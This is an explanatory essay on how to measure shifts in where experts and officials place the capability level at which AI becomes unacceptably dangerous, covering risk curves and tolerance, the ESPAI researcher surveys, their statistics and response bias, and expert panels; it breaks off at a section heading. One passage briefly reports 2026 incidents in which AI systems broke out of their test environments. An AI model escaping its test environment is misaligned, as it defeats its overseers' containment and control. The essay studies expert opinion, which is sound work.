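# Measuring shifts in where experts and officials place the AI danger line

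## What the danger line is and the ways it can move

The AI danger line is the level of AI capability above which a person or an institution judges the risk of catastrophe, or of humans losing control, to be unacceptable. Capability means what a system can do, such as writing software, planning a laboratory experiment, breaking into a computer network, or carrying out AI research without human help. Some people think the most advanced systems have already crossed the line, some would draw it at a system that beats humans at every mental task, and some see no level of capability that would worry them.

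The line can also move. In *upward drift*, it moves to a higher capability level, so more capable systems count as acceptable. *Downward drift* is the reverse. Upward drift can be sensible if engineers have learned to make highly capable systems safe, but it can also mean that people have got used to a danger that hasn't decreased.

Differences over where the line sits matter a good deal between rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and deterrence, argues that states will disable a competitor's project if it races toward a monopoly on very powerful AI, because the competitor threatens their survival whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and uses it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the pace needed to win a decisive military advantage raises the risk of losing control, and concludes that states should prefer slow, cooperative development. But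 fear of losing control can restrain both sides only if both see the danger at about the same point. Suppose American officials think the danger begins with AI that can automate AI research, and Chinese officials think it begins several steps later. American officials could then sincerely see an emergency in a project that Chinese officials sincerely consider routine.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that different parties will probably reach different conclusions about the balance of power, because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles and assessments of it are often wrong. Danger is hard to assess for the same reasons, so parties will probably disagree about that too.

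### Risk curve and risk tolerance

A small model shows what can make the line move. Let c be a level of capability. A person's *risk curve*, R(c), is the probability of some stated harm, say the death of ten million people, that they assign to each level. Their *risk tolerance*, t, is the highest probability of that harm they will accept. If risk rises with capability, the danger line is the level c* at which the curve reaches the tolerance:

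R(c*) = t

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that AI companies use nearly this procedure to help set their limits. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a capability could lead to harm to find the capability level at which the risk would become too high. Older industries write down how much risk they accept. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies did not appear to have such clear limits when Koessler and colleagues wrote.

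Take an invented scale of AI capability on which each step up multiplies the risk by ten.

| Case | Risk at level 2 | Risk at level 3 | Risk at level 4 | Tolerance | Danger line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | Level 3 |
| Risk curve falls tenfold | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Level 4 |
| Tolerance grows tenfold | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | Level 4 |
| Both grow tenfold | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1% | Level 3 |

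Someone who learns only that the line went from level 3 to level 4 cannot tell whether the person who set it now thinks AI is safer or now accepts more danger. In the bottom row, the person thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as before but also accepts ten times the risk, so the line has not moved.

A change in tolerance moves the line less where risk climbs more steeply with capability, since dc*/dt = 1/R′(c*). If the curve is steep enough, even a large change in tolerance has little effect. A slight loosening can move the line a long way where the curve is nearly flat.

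Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrated this problem in economics with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski gave imaginary proposers one of two motives, selfish or fair, and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, and the proposer is selfish in two of those four, so the offer alone cannot reveal the motive. Manski proposed asking people directly for their probabilities. For the danger line, that would mean asking how much risk they see at several capability levels and, separately, how much risk they would tolerate.

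The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) partly measures where experts place the danger line. The Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 111 US national security experts between April and July 2026. It asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, and what chance of catastrophe society should accept for the wealth and power that come from leading in AI. On the second question, 35% of respondents chose a limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% felt too uncertain to name a limit. Of the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

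The 61% figure is uncertain, partly because respondents chose ranges rather than exact figures. For 45%, the risk they expected fell in a higher range than the risk they would tolerate. For the other 16%, both fell in the same range, so the expected risk could be above or below their limit. The calculation also leaves out about half the sample, and the Institute recruited through professional networks, which may have favoured people who already took AI seriously. The answers suggest that many of these experts expect AI, on its actual course, to become riskier than they would tolerate, but they don't show at what capability level this would happen, because neither question named one.

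The risk curve can shift without anyone changing their mind about AI, because the risk at a given capability depends on the safeguards around it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's replies. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they put only five above 10%. The experts had to imagine the safeguards, so the size of the drop is a guess. Still, a danger line is hard to interpret unless the person who sets it specifies which safeguards they assume.

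Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that tolerance for AI risk has increased. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations invoke an arms race with China to justify weaker limits for military AI than the US set for nuclear systems during an actual arms race. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that experts in a democracy should quantify the risks and let society decide which to accept. Their evidence comes from the history of nuclear safety practice and from how AI developers use its vocabulary. This evidence makes it plausible that the danger line has moved up because tolerance increased, but they don't measure the same people's tolerance at two different times.

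### Four things that resemble the danger line

Researchers often quote a single number, *P(doom)*, their overall probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and another, Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. Such a number combines the risk curve with a guess about how capable AI will become. Suppose an engineer and an economist both say 5%. The engineer thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, but sees only a 5% chance that anyone builds it. The economist is sure that someone will build it, but gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone. If both would accept a risk of up to 10%, the engineer's danger line lies below superhuman AI and the economist's lies above it.

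A change in forecast dates can also be mistaken for a change in the line. Consider an official who would stop at AI that can run AI research unaided. In 2023 she expected such a system in 2042, and now she expects it in 2032. Her forecast has moved ten years closer, but she would still stop at the same capability. An earlier date can, however, be a reason to move the line. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 round of a forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises risk because society has less time to adapt. If the official agrees, her risk curve rises and her line ought to come down. A survey that collects only dates won't show whether it did. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the national security experts' tolerances varied widely,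 even though their dates for human-level AI were close to those of professional forecasters.

People can become more worried about AI without changing the capability level at which they think it becomes dangerous. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the views of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026, using only attendees whose two responses could be paired. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who wanted reducing that risk to be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room to rise, and ended at 96%. An attendee might believe that the risk is close to zero until AI matches humans, then jumps to 50%. If she leaves the event believing that it jumps to 70%, she is more worried than before but still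 places the danger line at human-level AI.

Support for regulation also doesn't show where someone places the danger line. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for its survey, 93% of respondents to the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory rules against AI cyber risks. Someone with a high danger line may back compulsory testing because good tests would let companies use stronger systems safely. A libertarian who distrusts regulators may have a low danger line but hope that companies stop voluntarily.

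### The parts of a written line

A danger line written into a company policy or a law has three parts that can change separately. The *capability threshold* is the ability that triggers a response. The *required response* is what the policy or law requires at that point, such as safeguards, a halt or a report. The *evidence standard* sets how sure one must be that a system has or has not reached the threshold, and who decides.

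Suppose a rule forbids developers from releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and requires outside testers to rule out that ability before any release. A later version might raise the threshold by replacing "guide a novice" with "design a new kind of weapon". It might keep the threshold but replace the ban on release with a report to a regulator. Or it might keep both but allow release unless the developer's own staff prove that the model has the ability. Each of these changes lets a more dangerous system through, but a reader who checks only the threshold will notice only the first. A revision could also lower the threshold while weakening the response, which would make a headline about a stricter threshold accurate but misleading.

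The responses Koessler and colleagues describe range from extra testing or a notice to the board of directors to a regulator's veto or an outright stop. A revision can change several parts of a policy at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists updated capability thresholds and new arrangements for governing and reviewing risk reports among the policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). The evidence standard could also slip without any edit to the policy, if Khlaaf and Myers West are right. They complain that AI developers have kept the engineering terms "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe) and "red-teaming" (a deliberate attempt to make it fail) but weakened the methods behind them.

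### What people say and what they do

A *stated line* is one that somebody announces in a survey answer, a speech or a policy. A *revealed line* is one that an observer infers from conduct, such as a pause in training or a withheld release.

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. According to a Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February, opened it only to a few partners for work on cyber defence, and released it to the public in June, once safeguards were ready. Taken at face value, the episode fits the danger-line model well. Capability stayed fixed while the safeguards improved, and at some point between February and June the risk fell below the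 level Anthropic would accept.

There are reasons not to take it at face value. Amodei was answering a critic who had accused the company of simply wanting to win the race. Companies also delay products because of chip shortages or legal concerns. Manski's problem applies here too, because the same four-month delay could come from a very cautious company with mildly worrying test results or a bolder company with alarming ones. Some forecasters in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel nonetheless read the withholding as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level.

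When a company withholds a model, it shows only where it draws the line for release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe Anthropic and OpenAI can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models, and part of the debate is about keeping future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had accepted a delay in training a recent model for security reasons. Training, internal use and public release can therefore each have a separate line. Employees can also draw these lines in different places than their company does, and employees told Mills they feared that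 executives would put profit first. Anonymous sources who choose to talk to a reporter aren't a representative sample of the workforce, but their accounts are a reason not to treat a company's conduct as the view of everyone in it.

### Following a line through time

Detecting a shift in the danger line takes at least two measurements. A *repeated cross-section* puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, as the research group AI Impacts did with its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A *panel* questions the same people each time, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. With fresh samples, the average can shift because different people answered, or stay the same while half the field grows more worried and half less. A panel shows who changed, although some members drop out and those who stay may be the most interested.

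The Harvard event shows how large the difference can be. Its extinction question was a slightly altered version of one in the 2023 ESPAI, where AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%. The Harvard audience started at 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points to the self-selected audience, differences in wording and answer format, and the passage of time, so the gap between the surveys isn't good evidence of a tenfold rise in under three years. The audience's rise from 50% to 70% is firmer evidence that people changed their minds, because the same 89 people gave both answers. However, they gave the second answer with the event fresh in their minds, and some of the change may have faded within weeks.

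A *conditional forecast* is a probability that assumes a stated event or capability level occurs, and it approximates the risk curve better than an overall probability can. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. Someone who agrees with both estimates and gives each scenario a 50% chance has an overall probability of 6%. If she comes to think rapid progress is 90% likely, her overall probability rises to 9.2%, even though both points on her risk curve stay the same. The two points are rough, because a world with slow progress until 2030 could still reach very powerful AI well before 2100.

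The Institute for Security and Technology now offers its survey as a baseline. The survey closed in mid-July 2026, before the summer's incidents in which AI systems broke out of their test environments, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure those incidents would have influenced the results. Anyone who repeats the survey should start from the full report, not the press release. The institute wrote in the press release that 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, but in the report, 33% is the median probability respondents gave to that outcome. Comparing a share of people with a median probability would show a shift even if every respondent answered exactly as before.

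## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

The longest record of what AI researchers think about the risk comes from ESPAI, a survey that AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In the summer of 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. By the autumn of 2023, that date had moved up to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both surveys, as it had been in 2016, but the distribution of answers shifted towards less concern.

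These figures are also old. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, and Katja Grace, who has led all four, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". They do not seem to have appeared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2023 wave. So does *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026), which asked 241 language models the ESPAI extinction question and compared their answers with human ones.

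The 2023 wave is more than three years old, which is too old to quote as what AI researchers think today. Its respondents expected the automation of their own job, AI researcher, to be among the last of the survey's milestones to be reached. By August 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work.

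### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts surveys people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. Until 2022 it drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes both of the later waves. For 2023, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but emails to 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 (15%) responded.

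In a pilot, the team offered 5% of the list $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for taking part, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. In the invitation, the team described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, so researchers had no special reason to respond or decline based on how worried they were about AI.

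Software assigns many of the survey's questions at random. This keeps the questionnaire short (about 16 minutes) while covering many topics, and lets the team compare answers to different wordings of the same question. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, while the other half estimate the probability that it will be feasible by fixed dates.

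Each respondent answers two questions about catastrophe. In the first, which is the same for everyone, they assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second is one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. One is about future AI advances in general, one is about humans failing to control advanced AI, and one, added in 2023, is about the next hundred years.

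AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. This makes ESPAI useful for tracking change, whereas most other surveys of AI researchers have run only once.

The table compares the three published waves. The 2016 respondent count and response rate come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2018 paper in which Grace and four co-authors reported that wave.

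| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 (a random half of authors) | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share putting that chance at 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar from AI advances | – | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of the same from failure to control AI | – | 10% | 10% |
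| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The new hundred-year question also drew a median of 5% in 2023.

The shift to earlier dates looks solid. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those given fixed dates put it 34 years away, but even that was less than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues estimate the shift at 12.5 years, with a margin of 7.6 to 17.4. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later.

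An earlier forecast date for HLMI is consistent with an unchanged estimate of its risk, because respondents answer the question about outcomes assuming that HLMI will exist, whenever it comes. Their answers need not depend on the date, so they are conditional forecasts, and the nearest thing in ESPAI to a point on the risk curve. If many respondents believed, as some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel do, that faster progress is riskier, something else must have lowered their risk estimates.

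### Why the median hardly moves

The date moved while the risk stayed at 5% partly because the two are calculated differently. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and take the year when the average reaches 50%, so every answer affects the date. The 5% is the median answer, which changes only when somebody's answer crosses the middle.

People also tend to give small probabilities as round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, and rarely 6% or 7%. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. About a fifth therefore gave an answer from 5% to just under 10%, and most of them presumably wrote 5%. With so many identical answers in the middle, the median stays the same even when some respondents change their answers.

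In a hypothetical survey with a spread close to the one in 2023, 42% of answers are below 5%, 18% are exactly 5% and 40% are above 5%. Then 7% of respondents change their answers from 1% to 20%.

| | Below 5% | Exactly 5% | Above 5% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 42% | 18% | 40% | 5% |
| After | 35% | 18% | 47% | 5% |

One researcher in fourteen has become twenty times as worried, but the median, which is the headline figure, is the same. It would stay at 5% until about ten researchers in a hundred had made the same change, and then it would jump, probably straight to 10%. Newspapers could then report that researchers' fear of AI had doubled, even though the last few researchers to change their answers had caused the whole jump.

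The 2022 wave was close to such a jump. In that wave, 48% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and a few others may have answered 6% to 9%, so two more people in every hundred giving higher answers would have lifted the median above 5%. A year later the median was still 5%, but the share at 10% or more had fallen to 38% and the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%. The average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, also declined slightly, which suggests that respondents moved somewhat towards the middle of the scale rather than becoming broadly more optimistic.

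The mean is sensitive to extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question in 2023. This was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If one respondent in a hundred switches from 0% to 90%, the mean rises by 0.9 percentage points. For tracking change, the share of people above a fixed cut-off is a better compromise. It registers anyone who crosses the cut-off, a single extreme answer has little effect on it, and a simple test can estimate how much of a change could be due to chance. It misses a move from 10% to 60% if both answers fall on the same side of the cut-off, so a careful report would give the share at several cut-offs.

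### How large a change has to be

Suppose that 38% of respondents in one wave and 43% in the next put the risk at 10% or more, with 700 answers each time. Different people answered, and two random draws from a field that had not changed its mind would also differ a little. The usual test divides the gap between the shares by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

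Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and p is the share in both waves combined, 40.5%. The denominator is 0.026, so z is 0.05 divided by 0.026, or about 1.9. This is suggestive but just short of 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about 6% of the time. With 741 respondents in each wave, the same gap would be significant. A survey needs about 1,500 answers per wave to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point change, and ESPAI first had that many in 2023.

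The actual figures were 48% of 559 people in 2022 and 38% of 2,704 in 2023, which gives a z of about 4.4. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that wide roughly once in 100,000 tries. The results on the extinction questions are less clear. Only 149 people answered the general version in 2022, so the share at 10% or more would have had to change by over eight points for the test to detect it, and "no change" on that question mostly means that the sample was too small to show one.

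The test accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that each wave is a fair sample of the same population, which is open to doubt here because completion rates differed. In 2022, only 73% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. Everyone was supposed to answer the question about long-run outcomes, but the 2022 results include no answer from 179 of the 738 respondents, most likely because they had already quit the survey.

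If those 179 had the same views as the rest, their absence does not bias the result. If they were half as likely as the others to put the risk at 10% or more, the true figure for 2022 was about 42%, and more than half of the apparent fall disappears. If practically none of them would have put it that high, the true figure was about 36% and there was no fall. Nobody knows what they would have answered. The drop from 48% to 38% is the best evidence in ESPAI of a change in perceived risk, but much of it could be explained if a moderate number of unworried people quit the 2022 survey.

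### Changes in who answers

The most visible change between the waves is the increase from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked its effect by splitting the 2023 sample. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, held very similar views to the full group. Forecast dates for HLMI differed by about three months between the two sets of venues, so the added venues cannot explain a 13-year shift.

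Even if the venues stay the same, the people surveyed change, because AI Impacts invites whoever published there in the past year. Newcomers to a growing field may think differently from those already in it. In 2023, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54.4% of those with five or more years in their field and 48.0% of those with twenty or more. About half had worked in their area for at least five years, so the share among newcomers was roughly 61%. If newcomers went from half the sample to two thirds, the overall share would rise by about one point without anyone changing their mind, which is too small a shift to worry about.

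Geography could matter more. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, while those who took theirs in North America or Europe gave 5%. The Asian group made up almost 40% of those who said where they had studied and answered the question about when HLMI would arrive. If a larger share of the field came from Asian universities, the median could therefore rise to 10% even if no researcher changed their mind. Publishing results by group and reweighting each wave to the same mix would correct for this, as would using a panel.

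Of the researchers invited to take ESPAI, 85% never answered, and critics suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to take a survey about it. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that the response rate is normal for a mailing of this size, which is true but doesn't rule out bias. Her evidence on the invitation is stronger. In 2022 she sent it out under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its alarm about AI, and every combination drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment. About 15% of people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, but human extinction first comes up on the third page, and many of them had probably left by then.

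Her best argument is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore cannot be the reason the figure is that high.

Grace also works out what would happen if the least worried 5% of respondents had left before the end and the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. A fairly large bias can therefore leave the median unchanged, and so can a fairly large change of opinion. This makes the median poor at detecting drift, though it is still good evidence against the claim that no serious researcher is worried.

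Her team also looked up a sample of people who had not responded. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with over 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. The industry gap is awkward because companies now build the most advanced systems, although industry and academic respondents had the same median of 5%.

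A constant bias would distort the level of worry that ESPAI reports but leave the trend mostly intact. If worried researchers were always one and a half times as likely to respond as unworried ones, the reported 48% and 38% would correspond to true shares of about 38% and 29%, still a clear fall. But a change in the bias could produce a fall even if opinion stayed the same. Suppose 38% of the field held the worried view in both years, and worried researchers were one and a half times as likely to respond in 2022 but only equally likely in 2023. The survey would still have shown a fall from 48% to 38%. An imbalance of that size is plausible, since it is about as large as the one between industry and academia. It is less clear why it would have disappeared in fourteen months, although AI Impacts has changed details such as the payment between waves.

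The bias may also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since few would spend a career on a technology they expected to end badly. Reminder emails can't fix this bias because it comes from choosing to survey AI researchers.

### Objections to the question itself

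Some critics would reject ESPAI even if everyone answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question and reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) argues that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and divided they are.

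Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that researchers' guesses at least show that people in the field are not confident of safety. Grace and colleagues publish the full range of answers, which is very wide. Most respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The objection about privileged access is weaker when the aim is to track a danger line. A danger line is a judgement, and surveys can record how a judgement changes even if it is inaccurate, just as a thermometer that reads three degrees too high still shows a fever developing. Changing the question would ruin the record, but ESPAI has mostly avoided that.

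O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and first reported it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They gathered the names of 165,226 authors who had posted AI papers to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them, offering no payment. Of those emailed, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 remained in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Grace's figure of 4% counts only those who remained in the analysis. ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who entered any response, so it is comparable to the 7.6%, which is about half as high.

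The survey described in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's article for the general public, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. The team coded 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named existential risk. The article's answer to the question in its title is "Our survey suggests not".

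The survey doesn't support that conclusion. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and a 95% chance of flooding the next election with lies may well name the lies as the biggest worry. The coders also put another 4% of answers in a separate category for alignment and control, and some of those surely concern the same fear. ESPAI's respondents fit this picture quite well. When asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes, the highest figure for any scenario, and 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. In both surveys, most AI researchers are hopeful about the technology and worry first about near-term harm. In ESPAI, many also see a chance of catastrophe that no aviation regulator would accept. Neither a researcher's worst worry nor their balance of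 hope and fear shows where they place the danger line.

### Other groups of respondents

A February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders found a median risk estimate of 25%, five times the usual ESPAI figure. People join the field because they think the danger is serious, so a high number is to be expected, but those who study a problem longest may also understand it best. ESPAI shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the extinction questions gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. No earlier wave of the safety leaders' survey appears to be public, so it is unclear whether their estimates have changed.

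The ESPAI series may be less smooth than the table suggests. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before and asked them to divide 100% among the same five outcomes of HLMI. Grace and colleagues report that the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, which makes the sequence 5%, 2%, 5%, 5%. Researchers may have been less worried in 2019, or a different team with a different questionnaire may have drawn different answers from a similar group. Either way, a median that can fall by more than half and then recover is weak support for the idea that opinion was steady throughout.

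More recent evidence hints that AI researchers' views have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, researchers chose which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. The results are not directly comparable, because the 2023 question offered no option to stop and asked which pace would make researchers optimistic, while the new survey asked what they favour. Still, a rise from 35% to over half in three years would be large, and it is plausible given how fast AI has advanced, which is a reason to ask researchers the 2023 question again in the same words.

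### What ESPAI never asks

ESPAI asks when AI will reach various abilities and how likely a catastrophe is, but not at what level of ability the danger begins. Its question about outcomes assumes HLMI, a single point very high on the capability scale. Two researchers could therefore both answer 5% while placing the danger line at very different levels. One might believe that nearly all of the danger arrives with the final step to HLMI, and the other that most of it is already there once AI can run a research laboratory by itself.

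Even the one point is imprecise, because the question is about the long run. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, so some of the 5% must apply to systems well beyond HLMI, though nobody can tell how much.

ESPAI doesn't ask about risk tolerance either. The mean estimate fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, which would make HLMI acceptable to someone who tolerates a 10% risk, but not to someone who tolerates 1%. Growing support for safety research doesn't show whether tolerance has changed, since people may want more research because they fear the technology more or because they now believe the research works.

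AI Impacts could close much of this gap cheaply. In the 2023 wave, respondents estimated when AI would gain abilities such as finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, or carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up without help. In a future wave, AI Impacts could assign each respondent one of these abilities at random and ask how likely a catastrophe would be if AI could do that and nothing harder, and then what chance of catastrophe the respondent would accept. With a few hundred answers per ability, the averages would give a rough risk curve, and the following wave could show whether it had moved.

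Researchers may resist naming a specific danger line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* summarises interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger held with 25 researchers. Fourteen ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet the group doubted that anyone could define good red lines for it. One complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway progress people fear. A survey question would face the same trade-off. "AI that can write a publishable machine-learning paper" is precise enough to use in repeated surveys, but a respondent could reasonably say that her fear begins at a different point.

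## Panels, tournaments and prediction markets

Because a panel surveys the same people in each wave, it removes most of the random variation in who answers and can detect a change of opinion with far fewer respondents than ESPAI needs. A researcher who is unusually worried in one wave is usually still unusually worried in the next, so subtracting her first answer from her second cancels out her standing pessimism.

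How much cancels out depends on the correlation between people's answers in the two waves, written ρ. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answer gives no clue to the second. If answers have the same variance σ² in both waves and n people answer each time, the variance of the measured change is:

- 2σ²/n with two fresh samples
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with a panel

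Fresh samples need about 1,500 answers per wave for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the share of people above some cut-off. A panel would need about 300 if people's answers have a correlation of 0.8 between waves, because the variance of the estimated change is then one fifth as large. Roughly 29 of those 300 would switch sides, perhaps 22 moving above the cut-off and seven below it, and the analyst could ask them why. At a correlation of 0.5, the panel would need 750 people.

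Panels have drawbacks too, including dropout. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the number of experts completing the panel's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% before the third. Suppose that 40% of the experts who stay after the first wave estimate the risk at 10% or more, compared with 30% of those who leave. With 23% leaving, the share would rise from 37.7% in the first wave to 40% in the second, even if nobody changed their mind. Counting only people who answered both times removes this false rise, but the result describes only those who stayed.

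Repeated questioning can also change the people who answer. Someone who spends most of an hour every month thinking about AI forecasts, and then sees what the other members said, may become better informed than her colleagues outside the panel, or more inclined to agree with the group. The organisers can check for this by recruiting some new members each year and comparing their first answers with the veterans' current ones.

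Following only the most worried panel members can mislead researchers. Some of them gave a high answer on a whim, and their next answer will tend to be lower even if nothing has happened. This effect, called regression to the mean, can look just like people getting used to a risk.

### What LEAP has recorded

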